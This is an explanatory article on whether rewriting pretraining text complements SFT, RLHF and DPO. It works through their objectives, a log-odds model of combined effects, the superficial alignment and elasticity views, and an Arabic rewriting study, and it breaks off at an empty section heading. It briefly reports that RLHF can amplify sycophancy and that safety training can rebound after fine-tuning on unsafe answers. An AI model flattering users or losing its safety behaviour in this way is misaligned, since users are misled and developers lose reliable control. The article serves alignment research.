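# Data rewriting compared with instruction tuning and RLHF as ways to align language models

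## What each method changes, and what "orthogonal" can mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Aligning the model means getting it to act as its developers and users intend. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) takes this to mean being helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can intervene at three points. They can change the text the model initially learns from, for instance by having another model rewrite abusive passages (data rewriting). They can fine-tune the model on example answers (supervised instruction tuning, or SFT). Or they can let the model write its own answers, ask people which ones they prefer, and train on the resulting scores (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). It is an open question whether data rewriting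 can replace the other two methods or add something to them. Some researchers call it "orthogonal" to them, which can mean at least three things.

For some years the question hardly came up, because alignment conventionally took place after a model's main training. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) calls the stage consisting of SFT and RLHF "Alignment" and notes that this usage is common. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading models of the time. A few groups had already filtered harmful text out of training corpora when Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, built preference scores into pretraining. They wrote that earlier work had almost exclusively adjusted finished models.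 Later, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, reworked a whole web corpus for safety, and Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added millions of documents about how AI systems behave. But most production systems still rely on alignment after pretraining, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026).

### The stages of training

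The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code for every stage of its models, so its Olmo 3 family is a convenient example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) first pretrained the model to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. This stage produces a base model. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, a base model completes text but does not follow instructions, and it indiscriminately reproduces the patterns in its training text, including toxic ones.

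Midtraining came next. It used 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy on mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a shorter run on long documents. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one that mixes specialised data with general text and is longer than fine-tuning but shorter than pretraining. Midtraining can also overlap with the phases on either side. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in midtraining, so their model saw example answers before SFT began, while Tice and colleagues generally count midtraining text as "pretraining data". Readers therefore need to check a study's training recipe to see when it changed the data.

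Everything after that is post-training. For Olmo 3, this was SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The first version of the largest reasoning model took about 56 days to train, including roughly nine days of post-training.

### Three objectives

In pretraining, a document is a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and training lowers the next-token loss

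$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities the model assigns with those parameters, and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position $t$. The term is close to 0 when the model gave the actual next token a probability close to 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The formula applies in the same way to an encyclopedia entry and an insult. Data rewriting changes the training text $x$ and keeps the formula the same.

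SFT uses nearly the same expression:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Now $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer the model should give, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in that answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before position $t$. The sum runs over the answer only, so the model learns to produce answers and not prompts. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that reran the later training of a small OLMo 2 model, lists cross-entropy (the usual name for this loss) as the objective in midtraining and cross-entropy on the assistant's tokens as the objective in SFT. Rewriting a corpus and writing example answers are therefore similar in that both supply text for the model to imitate, though at different times and in very different amounts. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written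 by contractors, then used the result as the starting point for their InstructGPT models.

RLHF works on answers that nobody wrote in advance. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. They then trained a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$ (with its own parameters $\phi$), to give the preferred answer of each pair the higher score. The target is a noisy one, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In the last step the language model generates answers and reinforcement learning adjusts it to achieve

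$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and answers $y$ that the current model produces. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from that copy's and is zero when the two are identical. A larger $\beta$ penalizes this difference more heavily. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates, because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

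InstructGPT also combined methods. RLHF had lowered the model's scores on some public benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues added ordinary next-token training on pretraining text to the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the last stage of Olmo 3's training, keeps the general scheme but replaces much of the human judgement with an automatic checker. The checker mostly scores correctness, which may have nothing to do with harmlessness.

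### Why experiments use DPO

RLHF requires several networks at once and fresh answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around this. For any reward $r$, they start from the known solution to the objective above:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible model and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate. But the standard model of pairwise choice, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is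 a loss that one can compute directly from the language model. Let $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive when the current model makes an answer more probable than the frozen copy does. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The average is over the stored pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly.

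Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a fixed list of answer pairs and a frozen reference model, with no reward model and no new answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. This appeals to researchers who have to put four or eight versions of a model through the same post-training, and it probably explains why experiments on this question so often use DPO in place of RLHF. The substitution is reasonable, but the two methods differ in practice even though they share an objective in theory. DPO learns from stored answers, often another model's, while RLHF scores whatever the current model writes. If changes to the pretraining text alter what the model tends to write, RLHF will respond to that more than DPO on a fixed list will.

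### One forum post under each method

Suppose a user of a local forum writes that boiling well water does not remove nitrate, which is true and useful. In the next sentence he calls the immigrant family farming uphill "vermin" and urges the neighbours to run them off their land. A web crawl collects the post. Developers who do not want their model to generate text like the second sentence can change the data in four ways.

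**Filtering** deletes the whole post, so the information about nitrate is lost along with the insult. In the notation above, the document's contribution to the loss becomes zero. Maini and colleagues rate each document for harm from 0 to 5 and use the higher of two classifiers' ratings, so that they miss few harmful documents. Losing one post makes no difference, but filters can remove a lot of data. When Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to remove text about AI systems, it flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, and they filled the gap by repeating documents they had kept.

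**Rewriting** uses a second model to revise the post according to instructions. The new version might keep the sentence about nitrate and drop the rest, or it might add that some residents blamed an immigrant family and explain what such language does. Maini and colleagues chose to explain. In one of their examples, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent talks about racism. The part they print leaves out the town and the year. Rewriting aims to preserve knowledge, but how well a given rewriter does so has to be measured.

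**Tagging** leaves every word in place and adds a special marker beside the abusive passage. The model learns the abuse and the marker together, so the operator can use the marker to steer generation. Maini and colleagues search for continuations in which the marker is unlikely to appear. Korbak and colleagues mark good segments as well as bad ones and start generation from the good marker. Part of the protection therefore depends on how the operator generates text.

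**Adding synthetic documents** also leaves the post unchanged and puts other texts into the corpus. In the version meant to improve behaviour, Tice and colleagues added articles, stories and textbook passages in which an AI system declines to take a tempting but wrong action. These documents made up about 1% of the training text, and none of them would mention nitrate or the family on the hill. Some additions come close to rewriting. Maini and colleagues also turned their most harmful web texts into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and says why. Such a dialogue could be based on the forum post, but it would not need to keep the post's facts.

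Suppose the developers train on the post as it stands and deal with the problem later. For SFT, a contractor writes a prompt, such as a request for a leaflet against the family, and a polite refusal. Training then makes the refusal more probable after that prompt. In RLHF, the model drafts several leaflets and perhaps a refusal, people rank the refusal highest, and training makes it more probable. DPO does something similar with one stored pair of responses. All three methods change how the model responds to prompts like those in the training set, but they don't change the post it learned from. The gain can be modest. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language.

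Maini and colleagues conclude from the weakness of such methods that "alignment is *not* unlearning", and that safety belongs in pretraining. This is a good argument against relying on post-training alone, but it is weaker evidence that clean text would be enough. Never having read an insult does not teach a model to refuse a request for one, and the model may well be able to assemble the leaflet from milder material. It also won't answer questions reliably. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a toolkit for post-training, calls SFT a prerequisite for both RLHF and DPO because a base model is very unlikely to produce responses that follow instructions.

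### Three senses of "orthogonal", and a separate claim

Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, so moving along one makes no progress along the other. The word is used more loosely for training methods. Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*, call rewriting and DPO "orthogonal" and "complementary" in a single appendix, and also say that the two are not "exclusive". These are different claims that need different evidence.

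The weakest sense of "orthogonal" is that the methods are *compatible*, meaning a developer can use both in one pipeline. One working model is enough to prove this. It is hard to see how the claim could fail unless the rewriter ruins the corpus, since rewriting changes the input to the first stage of training and DPO changes the input to a much later one.

A stronger claim is that the methods are *additive*, meaning that each contributes as much alongside the other as it does alone. Testing this takes a two-by-two design, with four models that differ only in whether they were trained on rewritten text and whether they had preference training. All four normally get the same SFT, because without it they could not hold a conversation to evaluate. Suppose we measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests made under a given attack that the model complies with, and three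 of the models have the following rates (the figures are invented).

| | Without preference training | With preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 40% | 20% |
| Rewritten text | 25% | ? |

Rewriting alone removes 15 points and preference training alone removes 20. If the effects add, the fourth model should score 5%. The *interaction* is the amount by which the joint effect differs from that sum. With $Y_{00}$ for the model with neither method, $Y_{10}$ for rewriting alone, $Y_{01}$ for preference training alone and $Y_{11}$ for both,

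$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{00}) - \big[(Y_{10} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{01} - Y_{00})\big] = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

A fourth score of 15% gives $I = +10$ points, so the methods' effects partly overlap, and a developer who has already used one gains less from adding the other. A score of 2% gives $I = -3$ points, so each method makes the other more effective.

Whether the methods appear to interact in this design depends on the scale. If the fourth model scored 12.5%, preference training would have halved the rate in both rows. The methods would look perfectly independent when compared by ratios, but would overlap by 7.5 points when compared by percentage-point differences. Because the rate cannot fall below zero, two strong methods must overlap on the percentage scale whatever their mechanisms. The estimate of the interaction is also noisy. $I$ combines four measurements, so if their errors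 are independent and of equal size, its standard error is twice that of any one of them. A small study can easily show that both methods help without reliably showing whether their effects add.

The third sense is that the methods are *complementary*, meaning that they prevent different failures. A single score cannot show this, even with all four cells filled in. The same models must be tested for several kinds of failure, such as abusive continuations, compliance with harmful requests, and deception. Tice and colleagues used synthetic documents about deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in their post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxicity, and they concede that this mismatch complicates a direct comparison. The tests should also include failures that a method may make worse. Casper and colleagues report that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want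 to hear, already occurs in pretrained models and that RLHF can amplify it.

Even when two methods can be combined, one may also be able to *substitute* for the other. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) notes that developers often combine instruction tuning with RLHF, but that instruction tuning can also replace RLHF when the example answers come from a model that has already been through RLHF, such as GPT-4. The new model then gets the results of RLHF without going through the procedure itself. Something similar can happen with rewritten text. Maini and colleagues produced their moral-education texts with an instruction-tuned Llama model, so training on such a corpus may pass the effects of that model's post-training to the new one.

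A fair test of whether one method can replace the other either gives both the same budget and compares the results, or sets a target result, such as an attack success rate of 10% with no loss of helpfulness, and compares the budgets needed to reach it. Otherwise, the comparison mostly reflects how much of each method the researchers used. Maini and colleagues generated over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, an amount that has no natural equivalent in preference pairs. Even with a fair budget, rewriting ordinary web text is unlikely to replace SFT as a whole, because SFT also teaches the model to answer at all. It is more useful to test the narrower claim that a developer who has rewritten the corpus can leave the safety examples out of SFT, or skip preference training for harmlessness, and still get a model that behaves as well.

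## What theory predicts when the methods are combined

For an idealised version of RLHF, a short derivation shows that the effects of cleaner training text and preference training should add, but only on the log-odds scale and only under assumptions that real training violates in several ways. Researchers also disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. The two main views, the superficial alignment hypothesis and elasticity, lead to different expectations about data rewriting.

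### The best model under a KL penalty

The solution that Rafailov and colleagues start from, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, takes only a few lines to prove. For a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is a sum over all possible answers $y$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Solve the formula for $r(x,y)$, as in the derivation of DPO, and put the result into the objective. The reference model cancels, which leaves

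$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for black-box agents, gives essentially this proof.

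Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, or how likely each answer was before scoring. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ represents new evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, or updated belief. In one example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the best model is then the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

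On this reading, preference training reweights answers the model could already give. An answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. If two answers have the same reward and one was twice as likely as the other, it stays twice as likely. Changes to the reference model's probabilities, including those caused by different pretraining text, therefore carry over into the final model.

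### Effects that add in log-odds

Sort the possible answers to a prompt into bad and good ones. Suppose the reward model gives every bad answer the same score and every good answer the same higher score, and let $\Delta r$ be the bad score minus the good one, a negative number. Adding up $\pi^*$ over each group and dividing makes $Z(x)$ cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{bad})}{\pi^*(\text{good})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{bad})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{good})} \times \exp(\Delta r/\beta).$$

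Preference training multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by a constant, which adds $\Delta r/\beta$ to the log-odds. Better training text lowers the log-odds before preference training starts, and neither effect depends on the other. Measured in log-odds, the two effects are therefore additive in the strict sense of the previous section, with an interaction of exactly zero.

This worked example uses two models that Tice and colleagues found to behave badly 45% and 9% of the time before post-training. The second model's corpus included synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. If $\Delta r/\beta$ is −2, a value invented for this example, preference training multiplies the odds of bad behavior by about 0.135. A later section compares the prediction with the rates Tice and colleagues found after post-training.

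| | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 45% (odds 0.82) | 10.0% (odds 0.111) |
| Improved text | 9% (odds 0.099) | 1.3% (odds 0.013) |
| Difference in rates | 36 points | 8.6 points |
| Ratio of rates | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Ratio of odds | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The same four models can support opposite conclusions, depending on how their rates of bad behaviour are compared. The improved text lowers the rate by 36 percentage points without preference training and by 9 with it. This interaction of +27 points suggests that preference training made most of the data work redundant. But the improved text also cuts the rate by a factor of 5 without preference training and 7.5 with it, which suggests that the methods reinforce each other. The smaller gap in percentage points therefore does not by itself show that post-training has overwritten the effect of the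 data. A large fall in the odds ratio would be better evidence of that.

Without the assumption that all bad answers earn the same reward, the constant becomes a ratio of two averages of $\exp(r/\beta)$, one over the reference model's bad answers and one over its good answers. Changing the training text can change the mix of bad answers as well as their number, so it can also change the constant.

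Suppose, again with invented figures, that preference training multiplies the odds of open abuse by $e^{-4}$ but those of veiled insults by only $e^{-0.5}$, because the reward model often misses them. If 80% of the original model's bad answers are open abuse, its rate of bad answers still falls from 45% to 10%. But if a rewriter caught open abuse and missed veiled insults, so that 80% of the improved model's bad answers were veiled, that model's rate would fall from 9% to 4.6% instead of 1.3%. The odds ratio between the two models would drop from 8.3 to 2.3, because both methods mostly remove the same kind of text. A rewriter that caught veiled insults well would have the opposite effect, since it would leave mostly open abuse, which preference training handles best.

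### Where the result stops applying

In practice, the reference model is the copy made after SFT. When no such model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Korbak and colleagues instead treat the pretrained model as the prior, in their 2022 paper. The table above does the same, but to match practice its left-hand column should contain the rates after SFT. We cannot calculate from the formula how much SFT changes those rates.

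SFT could in principle erase the difference between a model pretrained on raw web text and one pretrained on rewritten text. The same paper notes that supervised training minimises the divergence between the training examples and the model, and that this objective has no term for the model's earlier behaviour. With unlimited examples for every kind of prompt, both models would end up reproducing the examples. Real SFT sets are small and developers pass over them only a few times, so some of the difference may survive, most plausibly on prompts unlike those in the set. Whether the effect of rewriting survives SFT therefore depends on the examples and the amount of training, and no theorem guarantees that it will.

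Preference training also stops well short of its optimum. If people prefer the good answer to the bad one nine times out of ten, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model is $\ln 9$, about 2.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula divides the odds of bad behaviour by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. Bad answers would disappear from both models, and the training text would make no visible difference. But InstructGPT still produced toxic text after RLHF. Most developers probably stop long before the penalty balances the reward, so the size of the shift depends heavily on how long they train. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of the risks of using models as predictors, notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping at a chosen KL distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account does not yet explain why expected reward in real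 RLHF runs grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

Stopping early also tends to break additivity, because reinforcement learning trains on the answers the model writes. If answers are either good or bad, and the bad-answer rate is $p$, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds is $p(1-p)\Delta r$. At a bad-answer rate of 45%, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.25, and at 9% it is about 0.08. The cleaner model's log-odds therefore move about a third as fast at the start, since it makes fewer mistakes for training to correct. A fixed number of steps would take it less far, and the odds ratio would fall below 8.3. Some overlap between the methods is therefore likely even if the formula is correct about the optimum.

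Finally, some current reinforcement learning drops the KL penalty, especially when the rewards are verifiable. Any model that always gives a highest-scoring answer is then optimal, regardless of the prior. Korbak and colleagues call the result "distribution collapse" and cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which maximising reward made outputs less fluent and less varied. In mathematics and code, a checker that scores only correctness also gives the same reward to a correct solution whether it is courteous or abusive, so $\Delta r$ is zero. With the penalty, the odds of abuse therefore stay where they were, and the benefit of better text should survive training. Without it, both solutions are equally good under the objective, and the odds can drift.

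### The superficial alignment hypothesis

How much SFT changes a model is partly an empirical question, and *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most optimistic answer. Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align it.

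"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The model also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

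There is much less evidence on safety. Thirteen of the 1,000 examples showed the assistant wholly or partly refusing a toxic or malicious request. The resulting model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely. It answered only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent safely, and did worse when the intent was implicit. Zhou and colleagues give no comparable figure for a model trained without the 13 examples, so their effect is unknown.

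Later work has mostly challenged the claim about capabilities. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples. Performance in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning kept rising as a power law, with no plateau at a thousand examples. The models could also learn to use new knowledge after pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) examined the part of alignment that retraining only the model's output layer can reproduce, and found that it was not enough for reasoning tasks.

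Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the dispute comes from vague terms. They measure how superficial an adaptation is by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any working program gives an upper bound. With the largest Olmo 3 model, a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) reached 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The last few points required much longer programs, and SmolLM3, a small model, reached its best score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. Because the definition fixes a target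 score, it is compatible with the finding that more examples keep helping.

These results support a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain, though the post-training data included training examples for the same tests. The results cover only mathematics, translation and following instructions, and may not apply to harmful behaviour. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with work on safety.

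### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, agree that post-training is shallow but emphasise how easily it can be reversed. They call a model elastic if a simple operation, using far less data than the alignment did, returns it close to its pre-alignment state.

Their argument treats a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it briefly. They consider three datasets: $D_1$ for pretraining, $D_2$ for alignment and $D_3$ for a later disturbance such as further fine-tuning. They assume that the model compresses all three jointly and that the datasets are independent of one another. They also assume that probabilities within each dataset follow a Pareto distribution (a heavy-tailed one, with a few very common items and many rare ones) with the same parameters. Pretraining data must far outweigh alignment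 data, which must far outweigh the disturbance. Writing $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, they derive

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalised compression rates on the pretraining and alignment data, and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the disturbance grows, compression of the alignment data changes about $k$ times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. With 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, as for Olmo 3, and LIMA's 750,000 tokens of fine-tuning, $k$ would be nearly 8 million. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring much further.

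The theorem deserves some caution. Joint compression ignores the order of training, whereas real models are trained on the disturbance last. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical limitation. Their treatment of the normalised rate is also inconsistent. They define it, including in the proof, as a constant minus the ratio of compressed to original length, so a rising rate ought to mean better compression, yet they interpret it as worse. The argument therefore has to rest mostly on the experiments.

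The main experiment tests "resistance", the claim that moving a model away from its pretrained state is harder than moving it back. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three successive checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backward), and compared the training losses. The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on the general instruction set Alpaca, moving between the first and last checkpoints gave a loss of 0.235 forward and 0.167 backward. On safety data the difference was very small, with losses of 0.288 forward and 0.285 backward. The two directions use different answers as targets, so the gap may partly reflect how predictable each set of answers is.

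Ji and colleagues ran a second set of experiments to test "rebound". They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster before the decline levelled off. On both safety data and film reviews, the initial drop was steeper for larger models and for those with more pretraining data. On the reviews, they saw a similar pattern with DPO and when they reversed the order of good and bad training.

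That reversal suggests that misaligned fine-tuning is fragile too. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) confirmed this with models trained to give harmful advice, which returned to normal after a few training steps on good advice. They also found that alignment fades faster when the alignment data are narrow. Models that had learned one fixed refusal sentence lost their safety sooner than models that had learned refusals in ten styles, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety.

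Huang and colleagues also found that a model whose behaviour has returned to its starting point still differs from the original. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its safety score matched the original model's, and measured the average log-probability per token that it gave the safe answers. In one run, this was −1.38 for the original model, −1.15 for a model first given 128 steps of safe training, and −1.04 for one given 1,024 steps. Models with more initial safe training also relearned safe behaviour faster. A pull towards the pretraining distribution does not by itself explain these lasting effects.

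### What each view predicts for rewriting

If alignment only selects among things a model can already do, rewriting the training data should make little difference to ordinary conversations. SFT on a thousand good examples would make a model trained on raw web text answer politely almost as well as one trained on rewritten text, so SFT could largely substitute for rewriting. Rewriting should matter more for preventing misuse. A model trained on raw text would still be able to produce abusive material after SFT, and fine-tuning on a second small set of examples could bring it out. Rewriting could prevent this, provided the model cannot reconstruct the material from milder text.

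The measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose could test this, and they suggest a similar use for models with public weights. Researchers would look for the shortest program that gets a given level of harmful performance out of each model. If rewriting works, the program should be much longer for the model trained on rewritten text. But the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues imply a limit to this protection. If fine-tuning can teach new knowledge, an attacker with enough examples can put back what the rewriter removed.

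Elasticity gives rewriting a larger role, because rewriting changes the state to which the model returns. In the worked example, preference training brought the two models to 10% and 1.3%. If later fine-tuning reverses half of that shift in log-odds, they rise to about 23% and 3.5%. If it reverses all of it, they return to 45% and 9%, and the gap between them grows from about 9 points to 36. Even a modest addition to the corpus could have a large effect, since 1% of a trillion tokens is 10 billion, far more than most SFT sets contain. If rebound grows with model size and pretraining volume, the advantage of rewriting should be greatest for the largest models. Ji and colleagues mention cleaning the pretraining data as an effective way to make the final model easier to shape, but they consider it too expensive.

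However, a model can return only to behaviour that its pretraining text supports. A model pretrained on rewritten text could return to milder language, but it could return to refusals only if the corpus contained some, as in the dialogues of Maini and colleagues. Elasticity would also predict that such a model would need more post-training to learn anything its corpus lacks.

Testing the competing predictions requires measuring both models twice, immediately after post-training and again after identical further fine-tuning. If the further fine-tuning weakens only the preference training, both models' rates should rise while the odds ratio between them stays roughly constant. If it also erases the effect of the pretraining text, the odds ratio should fall towards 1.

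## A rewritten Arabic corpus with and without preference training

Liang and colleagues call rewriting and DPO orthogonal, and they also trained the four models needed for a two-by-two comparison. Their results show that a developer can use both methods on one model, but not that the gains add up. DPO raised the average score of the ordinary model but lowered that of the model trained on rewritten text. The comparison is also seriously flawed because the model trained on rewritten text had received 100 billion tokens of other training that the ordinary model had not. A smaller experiment in the same paper is better controlled but leaves out DPO.

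### The rewriting pipeline

Liang and colleagues use "native alignment" to mean changing the text a model learns from, and "post alignment" to mean SFT and RLHF. They chose Arabic partly because it has limited training text. They argue that for languages with plenty of text, throwing away bad documents is often more practical than rewriting them.

They first removed duplicates from web-crawled text, then had GPT-4 rewrite 10,000 samples according to written instructions. Rewriting the whole corpus with GPT-4 would have been slow and expensive, so they fine-tuned Qwen1.5-4B-Chat, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the 10,000 before-and-after pairs. This smaller model rewrote 10 billion tokens sampled at random from ArabicText2022, a public Arabic corpus. The output was about 14% shorter than the input, measured in tokens.

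Much of the rewriting was ordinary cleaning. The prompt has six criteria: grammar, cultural appropriateness, noise such as advertisements and web links, consistent style, formula formatting and code formatting. Only cultural appropriateness concerns values, and it requires the rewriter to exclude anything illegal or culturally offensive in Arabic contexts. The rewriter outputs "None" for passages beyond repair, so the pipeline also does some filtering. A summary elsewhere in the paper lists rules that the printed prompt lacks, such as keeping as much information as possible, correcting statements that involve religious taboos and not taking sides in controversies.

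In two of the four published examples, rewriting only removes web code and a shopping link from passages about Tom and Jerry and Harry Potter. In the third, the original tells women not to complain about cleaning the house and men to take out the trash, and the new version addresses the same advice to "an individual" and "a person". In the fourth, someone calls another person stupid and threatens to beat him if he breaks a Lego toy again. In the new version, the other person is careless and the speaker will be upset. Rewriting removed the stereotype and the threat, but the new text no longer accurately records what the two writers said.

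To measure the effect on toxicity, Liang and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on 8,000 texts before and after rewriting. Average scores fell by 32% for sexual content, 27% for hate, 21% for harassment and 17% for violence. The averages were low even before rewriting. The highest, for harassment, fell from 0.0293 to 0.0232. A set of texts with a low average score can still include a few very abusive documents, and the paper does not report how many of those the rewriter fixed.

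There is little evidence on whether rewriting preserves knowledge. The researchers checked 90 pairs by hand for false content and called the rate acceptable but did not report it. In a side experiment, they trained several other rewriters, each on 1,000 pairs, and had GPT-4 grade the output from 1 to 10. Rewriters trained on random samples averaged 8.6 for removing advertisements and 7.5 for content moderation, but only 6.3 for accuracy of information. Accuracy fell to 5.1 when the training pairs were ones whose text had become much easier to predict after rewriting, a sign of heavy editing. None of these rewriters produced the main corpus, but the grades suggest that heavier editing loses more facts.

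Rewriting also took a lot of computation. Liang and colleagues used 2,048 GPUs and needed 48 hours to generate the 10 billion tokens, compared with one day to pretrain the 8-billion-parameter model. If all the GPUs were busy throughout, rewriting took about 98,000 GPU-hours, twice as much as the training. Developers can reuse a rewritten corpus, as the group did when it trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text. However, the group gives no cost figures for SFT or DPO to support its claim that native alignment is often more cost-effective than post-training.

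### The two-by-two comparison

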